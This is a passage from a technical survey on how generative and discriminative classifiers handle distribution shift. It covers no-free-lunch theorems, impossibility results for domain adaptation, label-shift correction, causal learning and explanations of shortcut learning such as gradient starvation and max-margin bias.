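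They get a more useful bound for a learner that picks the simplest labeling consistent with the training data. If the learner trains on a small fraction θ of n inputs, and the correct labeling takes K bits to describe given the inputs, its error is at most about 2K/(θn). With K = 500, n = 1,000,000 and θ = 0.1, the bound is 1%, ignoring some constants. The learner is incomputable because no program can find the shortest program for every string, but ordinary compression software can approximate it.

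The bound also requires training inputs that are well spread over the input space. Lattimore and Hutter consider the 16 strings of four binary digits, with the first digit as the label. If the learner trains on the eight strings that start with 0, every label it sees is 0. The simplest rule consistent with those labels is "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. Choosing the training strings at random would very likely prevent this. But in many distribution shifts the training data come from only part of the input space, and a preference for simple rules does not protect against this kind of error.

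It is also unclear what should count as simple. Ebtekar and colleagues consider an unknown function f that takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18, with f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), calculated modulo 19, fits equally well and gives f(0) = 9. Each function belongs to some family of just 361 functions, so the usual advice to choose from a small family gives no reason to prefer either one. More generally, any set of preferences counts as a preference for simplicity in some description language.

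Their own proposal is to favor programs that are short given all the information available to the learner. They prove that another predictor can do better than this ideal learner only to the extent that it already contains information about the data. This result makes the dependence on background knowledge explicit, but the ideal learner is still incomputable, and favoring short programs is still a bias that one has to choose.

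Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to a similar step in explanations of deep learning. A classical theorem connects the simplicity of a whole class of models with a small gap between training and test error. Recent explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of the one model that training selects, for instance its small weights, and no theorem connects that with good predictions. Lattimore and Hutter's bound doesn't supply this connection, because it is useful only if the correct labeling is simple. In photographs of birds, however, a rule that identifies waterbirds by water in the background may well be simpler than any rule based on bills and feet.

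### Evidence from real datasets

Whether real problems are simple is partly an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* by using trained networks to compress labels. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, a suitable code can store that label in about 0.15 bits, compared with one bit for a label with two equally likely values. They added up the bits for all the labels, the compressed network and the program needed to unpack it. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried, the total was much smaller than a plain list of the labels. Random labels can almost never be compressed this much. Goldblum and colleagues also prove that, with enough randomly labeled examples, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing, even on the examples themselves.

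They then looked for a matching preference in the networks. They turned rows of tabular data, such as records of airline delays, into images with one pixel per feature, and trained small convolutional networks on them. Convolutional networks are designed for images in which neighboring pixels are related. The neighboring pixels in these images were not, but the networks still predicted well. A bound based only on how much the networks could be compressed explained most of their accuracy.

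Another experiment tested the language model GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas. The probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that could generate it, and larger versions of the model gave simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller versions did. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced repetitive sequences more often than irregular ones.

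All this is strong evidence that the uniform average doesn't describe the datasets people use. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) makes the same point using Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If that entropy is known to be low, the distribution can't be uniform, so the original theorem doesn't apply, although the paper proves a modified version for such cases.

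The evidence doesn't favor either family, however. The convolutional networks were discriminative classifiers and GPT-3 is a generative model of text, yet both were biased toward simple patterns. The evidence also provides little information about shifted data, which Goldblum and colleagues explicitly distinguish from the problems that no-free-lunch theorems concern. Labels can be compressible because of a shortcut, such as an image's background. If two labels are equally common and the background agrees with them 95% of the time, using the background alone reduces the average code length from 1 bit to 0.29 bits per label.

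A similar limit applies to their advice on choosing a model. Their calculation assumes that the validation and test examples come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, someone could use 20,000 validation examples to pick the best of 100 million models, and with more than 99% probability the chosen model's validation and test errors would differ by less than 3.4 percentage points. Choosing between a generative and a discriminative classifier should then be easy, provided the distribution doesn't shift.

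### Learners that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every rule from data to predictions has a bias, but they deny that this leaves standard methods without justification. They argue that many of these methods take two inputs, the data and a model that represents what the user is willing to assume. It is fair to expect such a method to do well relative to the model it is given.

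Their main example is empirical risk minimization, which picks the classifier with the fewest training mistakes from a set F supplied by the user. Its expected error exceeds that of the best classifier in F by at most √(log|F| / 2n), where n is now the number of training examples. With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, this bound is 1.9 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the classifier with the most training mistakes, has an expected error within the same distance of the worst classifier's. Both bounds hold for any distribution of the data, which is a clear reason to prefer the first method.

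Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how this guarantee can hold even though the two methods tie in Wolpert's average. Under that uniform average, even the best and the worst classifiers in F have errors close to one half, so finding the best one is hardly better than guessing. They also show that counting only unseen inputs, as Wolpert does, makes little difference. With 40 yes-or-no features, evenly distributed inputs and fewer than a million examples, the expected error on unseen inputs differs from the expected error on all inputs by less than about one in a million.

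Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, objects to such guarantees for another reason. The guarantees hold the target function fixed and average over possible training sets, whereas a practitioner has one training set and doesn't know the target. To apply them to the practitioner's situation, he argues, one needs an assumption about which targets are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald would put that assumption into the choice of F. Both sides agree an assumption is necessary, but differ on whether a method that takes one as an explicit input is already justified.

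This way of thinking suits classical generative classifiers such as LDA well, because their assumptions about each class are explicit. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that it suits neural networks less well. A large network can represent almost any function, so the choice of network expresses little of the bias, and much depends on which of many perfect fits training reaches. Adding a penalty for complexity doesn't remove the need for assumptions, since *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) describes a no-free-lunch result for that kind of learning too.

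Distribution shift is a more basic difficulty because the guarantee for empirical risk minimization assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say this assumption can't be relaxed very far. Once the distribution changes, the classifier with the fewest training mistakes may no longer be close to the best one in F.

### Wolpert's later reading

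According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Wolpert defended the uniform distribution in 1996 as the average case among all possible distributions over problems. By 2020 his emphasis had shifted to its use as a tool for proving things about other distributions, and he denied that the theorems are an argument for believing in it.

He emphasizes a simple formula instead. A learner's expected performance is the sum, over all target functions, of each target's probability multiplied by the learner's performance on it. A learner does well if it is "aligned" with the distribution, meaning that it performs best on the most likely targets.

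Showing that the real distribution is non-uniform is therefore not enough to justify a method. In the example with the three bill lengths, suppose the 1 cm and 2 cm birds are always of the same kind, so that WWW, WWL, LLW and LLL each have a probability of one quarter. This distribution is far from uniform, but both learners still score exactly one half. Wolpert would accept Lattimore and Hutter's theorem as a result about one particular prior, and he considers it fully consistent with his own results.

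Wolpert's favorite illustration compares cross-validation, which tests candidate methods on held-out parts of the training data and keeps the best, with anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst. By the theorem, anti-cross-validation wins on "as many" target functions as it loses on, if each win is weighted by its size. Wolpert thinks hardly any scientist would use it, but says that nobody has formalized the assumption that rules it out. He speculates that head-to-head comparisons may explain the preference for cross-validation, since one method can win by margins that the other never achieves even when their averages are equal.

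Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that cross-validation provably selects a candidate close to the best, while anti-cross-validation selects one close to the worst. That is convincing as long as the data distribution doesn't change. Under distribution shift, though, the candidate with the lower validation score can easily be the right choice, as in the earlier example of a classifier that used the bird and one that used the background.

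### Hume's problem

The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1739–1740 that experience gives us "no reason to draw any inference concerning any object" beyond those already observed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald divide Hume's argument into two parts. The first is that logic can't show that induction will work, since it could fail without contradiction. The second is that experience can't show this either, because arguing from past success already uses induction. The no-free-lunch theorems correspond to the first part, since they show that every learner does badly on some logically possible problems.

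Ebtekar and colleagues extend the counting proof to the second part. If every sequence of problems counts equally, then even after a learner has seen the complete solutions to many past problems, all possible next problems remain equally likely, so past problems can't justify a bias by themselves. They make the same point about evolution. If a population starts with an even mixture of all possible functions and only the creatures that answer correctly survive each day, the survivors still do no better than chance on a new question. This difficulty applies in principle to Goldblum and colleagues' evidence, which uses past datasets to support expectations about new ones.

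Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a less skeptical conclusion, following the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that doesn't mean all inferences need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. Someone who classifies X-rays can rely on facts about lungs and scanners. Those facts need support too, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the chain of justification may never end. But local assumptions like these are specific enough to examine and dispute.

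### What this means for the two families

Generative and discriminative classifiers are both rules that turn training data into predictions, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies equally to both. Any proof that one family is better must therefore assume something about the problem. In the results since 1975 these assumptions are explicit, for instance that the classes are Gaussian or that enough of the features are informative.

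When data shift, the assumption must also cover how the test distribution relates to the training distribution, which later impossibility results address directly. The *Waterbirds* training photographs are compatible both with test data in which waterbirds stay on the water and with test data in which most of them are on land, and more photographs from the original source won't show which to expect. A claim that generative classifiers cope better with distribution shift is therefore incomplete until it specifies the shifts, including which features keep their relation to the label and how strongly the other features were correlated with the label in training.

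## Impossibility results for changed data, 2010 to 2022

Wolpert's theorem concerns inputs that are missing from the training set. As long as the data keep coming from the same source, collecting more examples makes such inputs rarer. With 1,000 equally common inputs, for instance, a random sample of 10,000 examples misses on average fewer than one input in 20,000. After a distribution shift, more data may not help. Suppose every bird at the training site has a bill of 1 or 2 cm, and every bird at a new site has a bill of 3 cm. A million more birds from the training site would give no information about the birds at the new site unless some assumption connects the two sites.

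### Covariate shift is not enough

In domain adaptation, a learner receives labeled examples from a source distribution and unlabeled inputs from a target distribution, and it has to classify the target inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make this possible:

- Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same in the source and the target, and only p(x) changes.
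- The source and target inputs may have similar distributions. To measure this, one takes every region where two of the available classifiers could disagree and compares the share of source inputs in it with the share of target inputs. The distance is twice the largest difference.
- The joint error may be low, meaning that a single classifier does well on both distributions. The joint error is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any available classifier achieves.

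A learner can do well on the target data by minimizing its source error if the source and target inputs are similar and the joint error is low. This follows from an earlier theorem, which shows that a classifier's source and target errors differ by at most the distance between the two input distributions plus the joint error. Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition, whatever the learning algorithm.

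A small version of their construction shows why covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough. Each available classifier labels every bird with a bill shorter than some cut-off a waterbird. The source site has six equally common bill lengths, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22 mm, and all its birds are landbirds. The target site has the lengths 11, 13, 15, 17, 19 and 21 mm. The shares of source and target lengths in any interval differ by at most 1/6, and the distance is twice that maximum, or 1/3. With 1,000 interleaved lengths at each site, it would be only 0.002.

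No length occurs at both sites, so covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are. The target birds could all be landbirds or all be waterbirds, and the learner would receive the same data. If its classifier mislabels 30% of the target birds in one case, it mislabels 70% in the other. The two error rates always sum to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The theorem for random samples is that, for every learner and sample size, some labeling gives an error of at least 50% with probability at least 50%.

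The case with only waterbirds at the target site is odd, because the kind of bird would change with every millimeter. Assuming a low joint error rules this case out, since every cut-off has a joint error of at least 5/6 there. But the learner can't check that assumption without target labels.

A similar construction works for covariate shift with a low joint error. Suppose source bills are spread evenly from 0 to 100 mm. Birds with bills between 85 and 95 mm are landbirds, and all others are waterbirds. The target bills all lie between 95 and 100 mm, at lengths that never occur in the source. If the target birds are waterbirds, a cut-off at 100 mm mislabels 10% of the source and none of the target. If they are landbirds, a cut-off at 85 mm mislabels 5% of the source and none of the target. The joint error is low in both cases, and again the learner can't tell which one holds.

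This example also shows the risk in reweighting, a common remedy that weights training examples more heavily the more they resemble the target inputs. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 85 mm because that cut-off makes fewer mistakes on the source. Reweighting gives the most weight to the source birds with the longest bills, which are all waterbirds, and so puts the cut-off at 100 mm. This reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the target birds are waterbirds, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are landbirds.

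The examples keep source and target inputs completely separate for simplicity, but Ben-David and colleagues note that giving every input a tiny probability in both distributions would not change the results. Covariate shift helps only if the learner sees the same inputs several times, which almost never happens with photographs. Ben-David and Urner (2012) later showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under much stronger assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, though in some settings most of those examples can be unlabeled target inputs, which are usually cheaper. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, list further impossibility results up to 2019, all for learners without target labels.

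### A classifier that may abstain

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, get a guarantee by letting the classifier abstain. They assume some rule from a known family of limited complexity labels every input correctly. Given unlabeled target inputs, the learner can then limit its mistakes to any chosen share of target inputs while abstaining on only a small share of source inputs.

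However, the classifier may abstain on much of the target. In a version of their example, the available classifiers are straight lines through the center of a compass. The training points are north and south, with opposite labels, and the test points are north, south, east and west. A nearly horizontal line separates north from south, but tilting it slightly either way swaps the labels of east and west. The training labels therefore don't determine the labels of east and west, and the classifier has to abstain on half of the test points. At the site with odd bill lengths, it might have to abstain on every bird.

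### Learned representations against a constant one

In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) considered a learner that has no target data, not even unlabeled inputs. In their classifiers, an encoder turns each input into a representation, such as a list of numbers, and a predictor turns the representation into a label. They compared the learned representation with a constant one, which is the same for every input. The best predictor for a constant representation always gives the most common source label.

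Ruan and colleagues remove sampling error by letting the predictor minimize its error on the whole source distribution, as if the training data were unlimited. They count the predictor that does worst on the target when several are equally good on the source but differ elsewhere.

Their Proposition 1 states that for every target domain outside the training range on which the learned representation beats the constant one, there are many on which it is worse. The formal version, for ordinary classification error, rests on these assumptions:

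- Each input has a unique best label, which is the same in every domain that contains the input. This is a slightly weaker form of covariate shift.
- Every domain contains at least one example for each possible label.
- One label is more common in the source than any other, and at least two possible inputs never occur there.
- At least one "good" target domain exists, made up only of inputs that never occur in the source, on which the learned representation does better than the constant one.

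The proof in the paper's appendix constructs the bad domains directly. For example, if 60% of the source photographs show landbirds, a classifier using the constant representation always predicts "landbird".

1. The learned representation does better on the good domain, so it must lead to "waterbird" for at least one photograph outside the source. Call this photograph x*.
2. The source data place no constraint on the label of x*, so it could be a landbird. Construct a domain in which it is one, and give x* a probability of 1 − δ. Spread the remaining δ over the source photographs in their original proportions, so that every label still occurs.
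3. The learned representation gives the wrong answer for x*, so its error is at least 1 − δ. The constant one is right about x*, so its error is at most δ.
4. The learned representation is therefore worse whenever δ is below 1/2. Each such δ gives a different bad domain, and there are infinitely many.

With δ = 0.1, the learned representation is wrong at least 90% of the time and the constant representation only 4% of the time. If the encoder is random and the prediction for x* is "waterbird" only with probability q, the same argument works for any δ below q/(1 + q).

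The word "many" refers to the possible values of δ, and the proposition doesn't show how likely a bad domain is. Few real datasets consist almost entirely of copies of one photograph, as the bad domains can. The good and bad domains may also give x* different labels, and the source data can't show which label will apply. So the result rules out a guarantee for unknown target domains, but a representation could still do well on most shifts that occur in practice. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the proposition may explain why specialized methods for unseen domains had not beaten ordinary training on standard benchmarks. That is possible, although those benchmarks were not built to defeat a particular representation.

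Ruan and colleagues also describe what would work if something is known about the target domains. A representation is optimal if it preserves what is needed to predict the label in every domain and takes the same set of values in each. Captions can help a model learn such a representation. A photograph and a sketch of a duck look different, but people describe them in similar words, so a model that learns to match images with captions tends to represent them similarly. Ruan and colleagues see this as one reason that CLIP, which learns this way, is robust.

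### What each family needs to stay fixed

A discriminative classifier is suited to covariate shift because the p(y|x) it has learned stays correct. A generative classifier is suited to label shift because only p(y) changes, so its models of p(x|y) remain valid.

Under covariate shift, the discriminative classifier's advantage depends on whether its model has the right form. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues for models that do. Under certain conditions, fitting such a model to source data alone is enough, and the excess loss on the target shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of source examples. The excess loss is larger for any given n if the source inputs give little information about the parameters that matter for the target. The assumed form provides the missing connection between the two distributions, as when logistic regression extends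 a line fitted to birds with 1 and 2 cm bills to birds with 3 cm bills. A generative model of the right form would also work, since Bayes' rule then gives the same p(y|x).

If the model's form is wrong, the best fit depends on where the training inputs lie. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) add in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the prediction rule may need to change even when p(y|x) is stable. With finite data, a learner may choose a simple function that fits well where source inputs are common but badly where target inputs are common.

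### Correcting for a new prior

Medical diagnosis is the usual example of label shift. Suppose 10% of the patients in the training data have pneumonia, and a certain finding on an X-ray is four times as probable in patients with pneumonia as in other patients. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this likelihood ratio:

- With a prior of 10%, the odds are 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, so the probability of pneumonia is 4/13, or 31%.
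- During an outbreak in which the prior rises to 50%, the odds are 1 × 4 = 4, so the probability is 80%.

The finding is as common within each group of patients as before, but the most probable diagnosis changes. To update a generative classifier, one only has to replace the old p(y) with the new one. A discriminative classifier trained before the outbreak still gives 31%.

That is easy to fix, however. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the formula, which was already well known. It multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by the ratio of the new prior to the old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here the weight for pneumonia is 0.308 × 0.5/0.1 = 1.54 and for no pneumonia 0.692 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.38, so the corrected probability of pneumonia is 1.54/1.92, or 80%. In logistic regression,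 this amounts to adding log 9, or about 2.2, to the constant b.

The new prior is often unknown, but it can be estimated from unlabeled data. Suppose tests on labeled data show that the classifier flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. Under label shift, these rates stay the same. If the classifier now flags 45% of all patients, the new share q of patients with pneumonia must satisfy 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.45, so q is 50%, not the 45% that counting flagged patients would give.

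Saerens and colleagues describe this as the standard method. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the labeled and unlabeled samples grow. The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as its pattern of predictions differs enough between the classes. The proof also requires the training data to include every class that occurs later.

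Saerens and colleagues proposed another method, which starts with the old prior and corrects all the outputs on the new data. It then uses the average corrected probability of each class as the next estimate of that class's prior, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. They tested it with a small neural network on artificial data with 20 features and two Gaussian classes. The classes were equally common in the training sets, but class 1 made up from 10% to 90% of the test sets. The table gives averages over ten runs.

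| True share of class 1 in the test set | Estimated share | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with estimated share | Accuracy with true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

The correction recovered most of the possible gain when the classes were very unequal, and made no difference at class shares of 40% and 60%. So label shift alone is not a strong reason to prefer a generative classifier. A generative model is convenient because it models p(y) separately, but a discriminative classifier with reasonably accurate probabilities can make the same adjustment.

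### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Schölkopf and colleagues offer a way to judge which part of a distribution is likely to stay fixed. They assume that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect is independent of how the cause is distributed. A change in the cause's distribution therefore gives no reason to expect the mechanism to change.

In causal learning, the input is the cause and the label is the effect. The mechanism is p(y|x), so a change in p(x) leads to covariate shift. In anticausal learning, the label is the cause. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7. The mechanism is p(x|y), so a change in how often people write 7s leads to label shift. For such problems, Schölkopf and colleagues generally recommend modeling p(x|y) and then applying Bayes' rule, as a generative classifier does.

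They illustrate this with a sum of two uniform variables. Suppose the cause y is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and its effect x is y plus an error spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average x for a given y is y. The average y for a given x equals x in the middle of the range but differs from x near the ends. For x = 10.5, y must lie between 9.5 and 10, so its average is 9.75. If y ranged up to 20 instead, the average would be 10.5. The rule for predicting the cause therefore depends on how the cause is distributed, while the rule for predicting the effect does not.

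The independence assumption also implies that extra unlabeled inputs should not help in a causal problem, because p(x) contains no information about p(y|x), but that they might help in an anticausal one. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against published results on regression. Unlabeled data reduced the error in all seven datasets that they judged anticausal (p = 0.016), but made no significant difference in the nine they judged causal (p = 0.65). This is some support for the assumption, although the datasets were few, the sorting was subjective and the experiments did not involve distribution shift.

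If the account is right, it matters for image recognition. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that many classifiers seemed to predict causes from effects, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) adds that p(y|x) should be expected to stay fixed only when x causes y. But it is not always clear whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. In Lipton and colleagues' example, the label records whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia. If the physician relied on the X-ray, the image is partly a cause of the label.

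Schölkopf and colleagues also limit their analysis to one cause and one effect, with no hidden common cause. They acknowledge that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism can both change, for example when selection into the dataset depends on a common effect of the two variables. Shortcuts often arise in more complicated settings like these. In *Waterbirds*, the researchers chose which backgrounds to combine with which birds, so the kind of bird did not cause the background.

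### When a shortcut's correlation changes

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, both before and after a shift. A long bill is the core feature, found in 80% of waterbirds and 20% of landbirds. The background matches the kind of bird in 95% of the training photographs, independently of the bill within each class. In training, the probability that a photograph shows a long bill and a land background is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for waterbirds and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 for landbirds. A long-billed bird over land therefore has a 0.04/0.23, or 17%, probability of being a waterbird. The table shows how this changes when the background matches less often.

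| How often the background matches | Share of waterbird photographs with a long bill over land | Share of landbird photographs with a long bill over land | Probability that such a bird is a waterbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 4% | 19% | 17% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| 10% | 72% | 2% | 97% |

Both p(x|y) and p(y|x) change, so this is neither label shift nor covariate shift. With unlimited training data and a model of the right form, generative and discriminative classifiers would both learn the 17% and predict "landbird". Correcting for a new prior would not help, because the classes are equally common throughout.

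Li and colleagues expect a generative classifier to learn which features correlate more consistently with the label and give them more weight. But in this example's training data, the background agrees with the label 95% of the time and the bill only 80%, so weighting by consistency favors the background, which is the shortcut.

The relation between the bill and the label stays fixed, so someone who knows this can train either kind of classifier on the bill alone. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar situation, in which the label influences the color of a digit in an image and that relation later changes. Its method learned classifiers that worked on new combinations of digit and color in a toy dataset, but it requires knowing in advance which variable accounts for the shift.

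Without such knowledge, one family can outperform the other under this kind of shift only because the data are finite, because their models are wrong in different ways, or because training produces different rules among those that fit equally well.

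## Why discriminative training relies on shortcuts: the explanations of 2020 and 2021

The ResNet-50 described earlier could have fitted its *Waterbirds* training photographs by looking only at the birds, yet it mislabeled 40% of the test photographs in its worst group. Papers from 2020 and 2021 offer two main explanations. One is that the shortcut soon fits most of the training examples, after which little loss remains for training to reduce by learning the core feature. The other is that gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest weights, and using the shortcut can require smaller weights than using the core feature.

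### A test case with all three kinds of feature

Theorists study both explanations on artificial data in which they control every feature. In the version that Li and colleagues use:

- The label y is +1 or −1.
- The core feature is Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation σ.
- The shortcut equals B times y with probability ρ, and −B times y otherwise.
- The other d − 2 features are noise, each Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_noise.

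With ρ = 0.9 and σ = 0.15, the shortcut alone gives 90% accuracy, while the core feature has the wrong sign less than once in ten billion examples. B controls the size of the shortcut but not its reliability. Having many noise features makes memorizing possible, because each training example then has its own pattern of noise, and weights that match this pattern change the score of that example and hardly any other.

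The original form comes from Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 paper on overparameterization. Their shortcut is also Gaussian, centered on +1 or −1. They divide the noise variance by the number of noise features, so that adding more of them doesn't increase the total noise. Their main theorem also assumes a much less reliable core feature, with σ of at least 1, which has the wrong sign at least 16% of the time. The two-valued shortcut of size B appears in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020).

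### Gradient starvation

In logistic regression, an example's score is the weighted sum of its features, and its margin is that score times its label, which is +1 or -1. A positive margin means a correct prediction. The prediction error, 1/(1 + e^margin), determines how much the example changes the weights during training.

This calculation uses 32 training examples, three of them in the minority groups, with B = 10 and 1,022 noise features of variance 0.36. All weights start at zero, and the step size is 0.1. The figures below ignore small overlaps between the noise patterns of different examples.

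1. At first every margin is 0 and every error is 0.5. The first step raises the core feature's weight to 0.05 and the shortcut's weight to about 0.41. The shortcut gains more because its values are ten times as large, even though the three minority examples pull its weight the other way.
2. The shortcut now adds about 4.1 to the margin of each majority example, noise adds 0.6 and the core feature adds 0.05. The error on these examples drops from 0.5 to about 0.009, so their pull on the core feature is only 2% of what it was.
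3. The minority examples have margins of about −3.4 and errors of 0.97, so most of the remaining pull comes from them. The next step raises their margins by about 1.1 through the noise features and by 0.8 through a smaller shortcut weight, but by only 0.01 through the core feature.

Further steps mostly memorize the minority examples. Once their errors are small too, almost nothing is left to increase the core feature's weight.

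The term "gradient starvation" comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They showed that when one feature is present in every example of a class and another in only some, the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition, in which one feature starves a second if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They used a linear approximation of very wide networks to prove that this happens with two coupled features of unequal strength.

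They also proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty on the square of the network's output. This penalizes very confident predictions, so the shortcut can't dominate the score as easily. They tested it on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Color agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grayscale images. The network with spectral decoupling had still learned the color, since it scored 9.4% on blank colored images, close to the 10% expected from following color alone. But it had also learned the digit shapes, which usually outweighed the color.

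However, Colored MNIST is weak evidence that starvation is the cause. A quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time, while the color agrees about 85% of the time. Even the most accurate classifier for the training data would follow the color whenever the two disagree. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned all the methods on the test data, as they acknowledge.

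CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, is a better test because hair color is visible in the image. The task is to tell blond from dark hair. Gender is the shortcut, and blond men make up only 0.85% of the training data. A variant of spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. The variant has four settings to tune, so the comparison with ordinary training is less direct.

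Gradient starvation depends on a loss that flattens once the label is predictable. A generative classifier's loss also depends on how well it models the input. Li and colleagues later measured gradients in both kinds of model to see whether this difference matters.

### Why small weights matter

The other explanation concerns where training ends up if it continues long enough. If one linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly, so do many others, and scaling up the weights of any of them always reduces the logistic loss. The weights therefore grow without limit. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that their direction converges to the max-margin solution.

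The loss on a correctly classified example shrinks roughly like e^(−margin), so an example with a margin of 10 influences training about seven times as much as one with a margin of 12. If all weights double, the margins become 20 and 24, and the ratio rises to about 55. As the weights keep growing, eventually only the examples closest to the boundary matter, and training moves the boundary away from them.

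Finding the boundary furthest from the nearest examples is the same problem as finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, where "smallest" means the lowest sum of squared weights. A feature with large values therefore adds less to this sum for the same increase in margin. With B = 10, a weight of only 0.1 on the shortcut adds 1 to a margin and 0.01 to the sum. The core feature needs a weight of about 1 to add the same margin.

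Soudry and colleagues also showed that convergence is very slow. For almost all datasets, the gap between the current direction and the max-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. The max-margin solution is therefore a better guide to where training is heading than to the exact weights of a model trained for a day.

### A rough estimate for 32 examples

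The same 32 examples show how the demands of each strategy depend on the noise. This estimate compares only pure strategies and treats the noise vectors of different examples as perpendicular, which is nearly true with 1,022 noise features.

If the classifier uses only the core feature, its weight must give every example a margin of at least 1. Among 32 draws, the lowest value of the core feature times the label is typically about 2.07 standard deviations below the mean, or 1 − 2.07 × 0.15 = 0.69. The weight must therefore be 1/0.69 = 1.45, and its square is 2.1.

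Each noise vector has a squared length of about 1,022 × 0.36 = 368. Raising one example's margin by 1 through its own noise vector adds 1/368 to the squared norm of the weights, so memorizing all 32 examples adds 32/368 = 0.087.

A classifier can use the shortcut and memorize the minority examples. A shortcut weight of 0.1 gives all 29 majority examples a margin of 1 and adds 0.01 to the squared norm of the weights. It also gives the three minority examples a margin of −1, so the weights on the noise have to raise each margin by 2. The squared norm grows with the square of that increase, so this adds 3 × 4/368 = 0.033, for a total of 0.043.

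| Strategy | Squared weights, noise variance 0.36 | Squared weights, noise variance 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Memorizing everything through noise | 0.087 | 31 |
| Shortcut plus memorizing the minority | 0.043 | 12 |

With a noise variance of 0.36, the shortcut strategy needs about a fiftieth of the squared weights that the core feature needs, even though the core feature is almost perfectly reliable. With a variance of 0.001, each noise vector has a squared length of only about 1, so memorizing needs large weights and the core feature needs the smallest. The switch between the two strategies happens at a variance of about 0.006. If the variance is 0.36 but the shortcut is small, with B below about 4.3, memorizing everything would need smaller squared weights than using the shortcut.

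The actual max-margin solution can mix these strategies, so the totals indicate only which one it relies on more. Li and colleagues ran logistic regression and LDA on this kind of data, varying B and the noise variance.

### Larger models and minority groups

Sagawa and colleagues used a similar argument to explain why larger models can do worse on minority groups. In their setup, the core feature is so noisy that a model relying on it has to memorize a constant fraction of all training examples, so its squared weights grow with the size of the whole training set. A model that relies on the shortcut has to memorize only the minority, so its squared weights grow with the number of minority examples. They proved that a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group when the minority is small enough and the shortcut precise enough.

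In their experiments, they gave each group equal total weight in the loss, a common way to protect minority groups. They varied the width of a small ResNet on CelebA and the number of random features available to logistic regression on Waterbirds and simulated data.

| Data | Worst-group accuracy of a model too small to fit all training examples | Worst-group accuracy of models that fit them all |
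|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | below 40% at the largest sizes |
| *Waterbirds* | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |
| Simulated | 71.5% | about 45% at the largest sizes |

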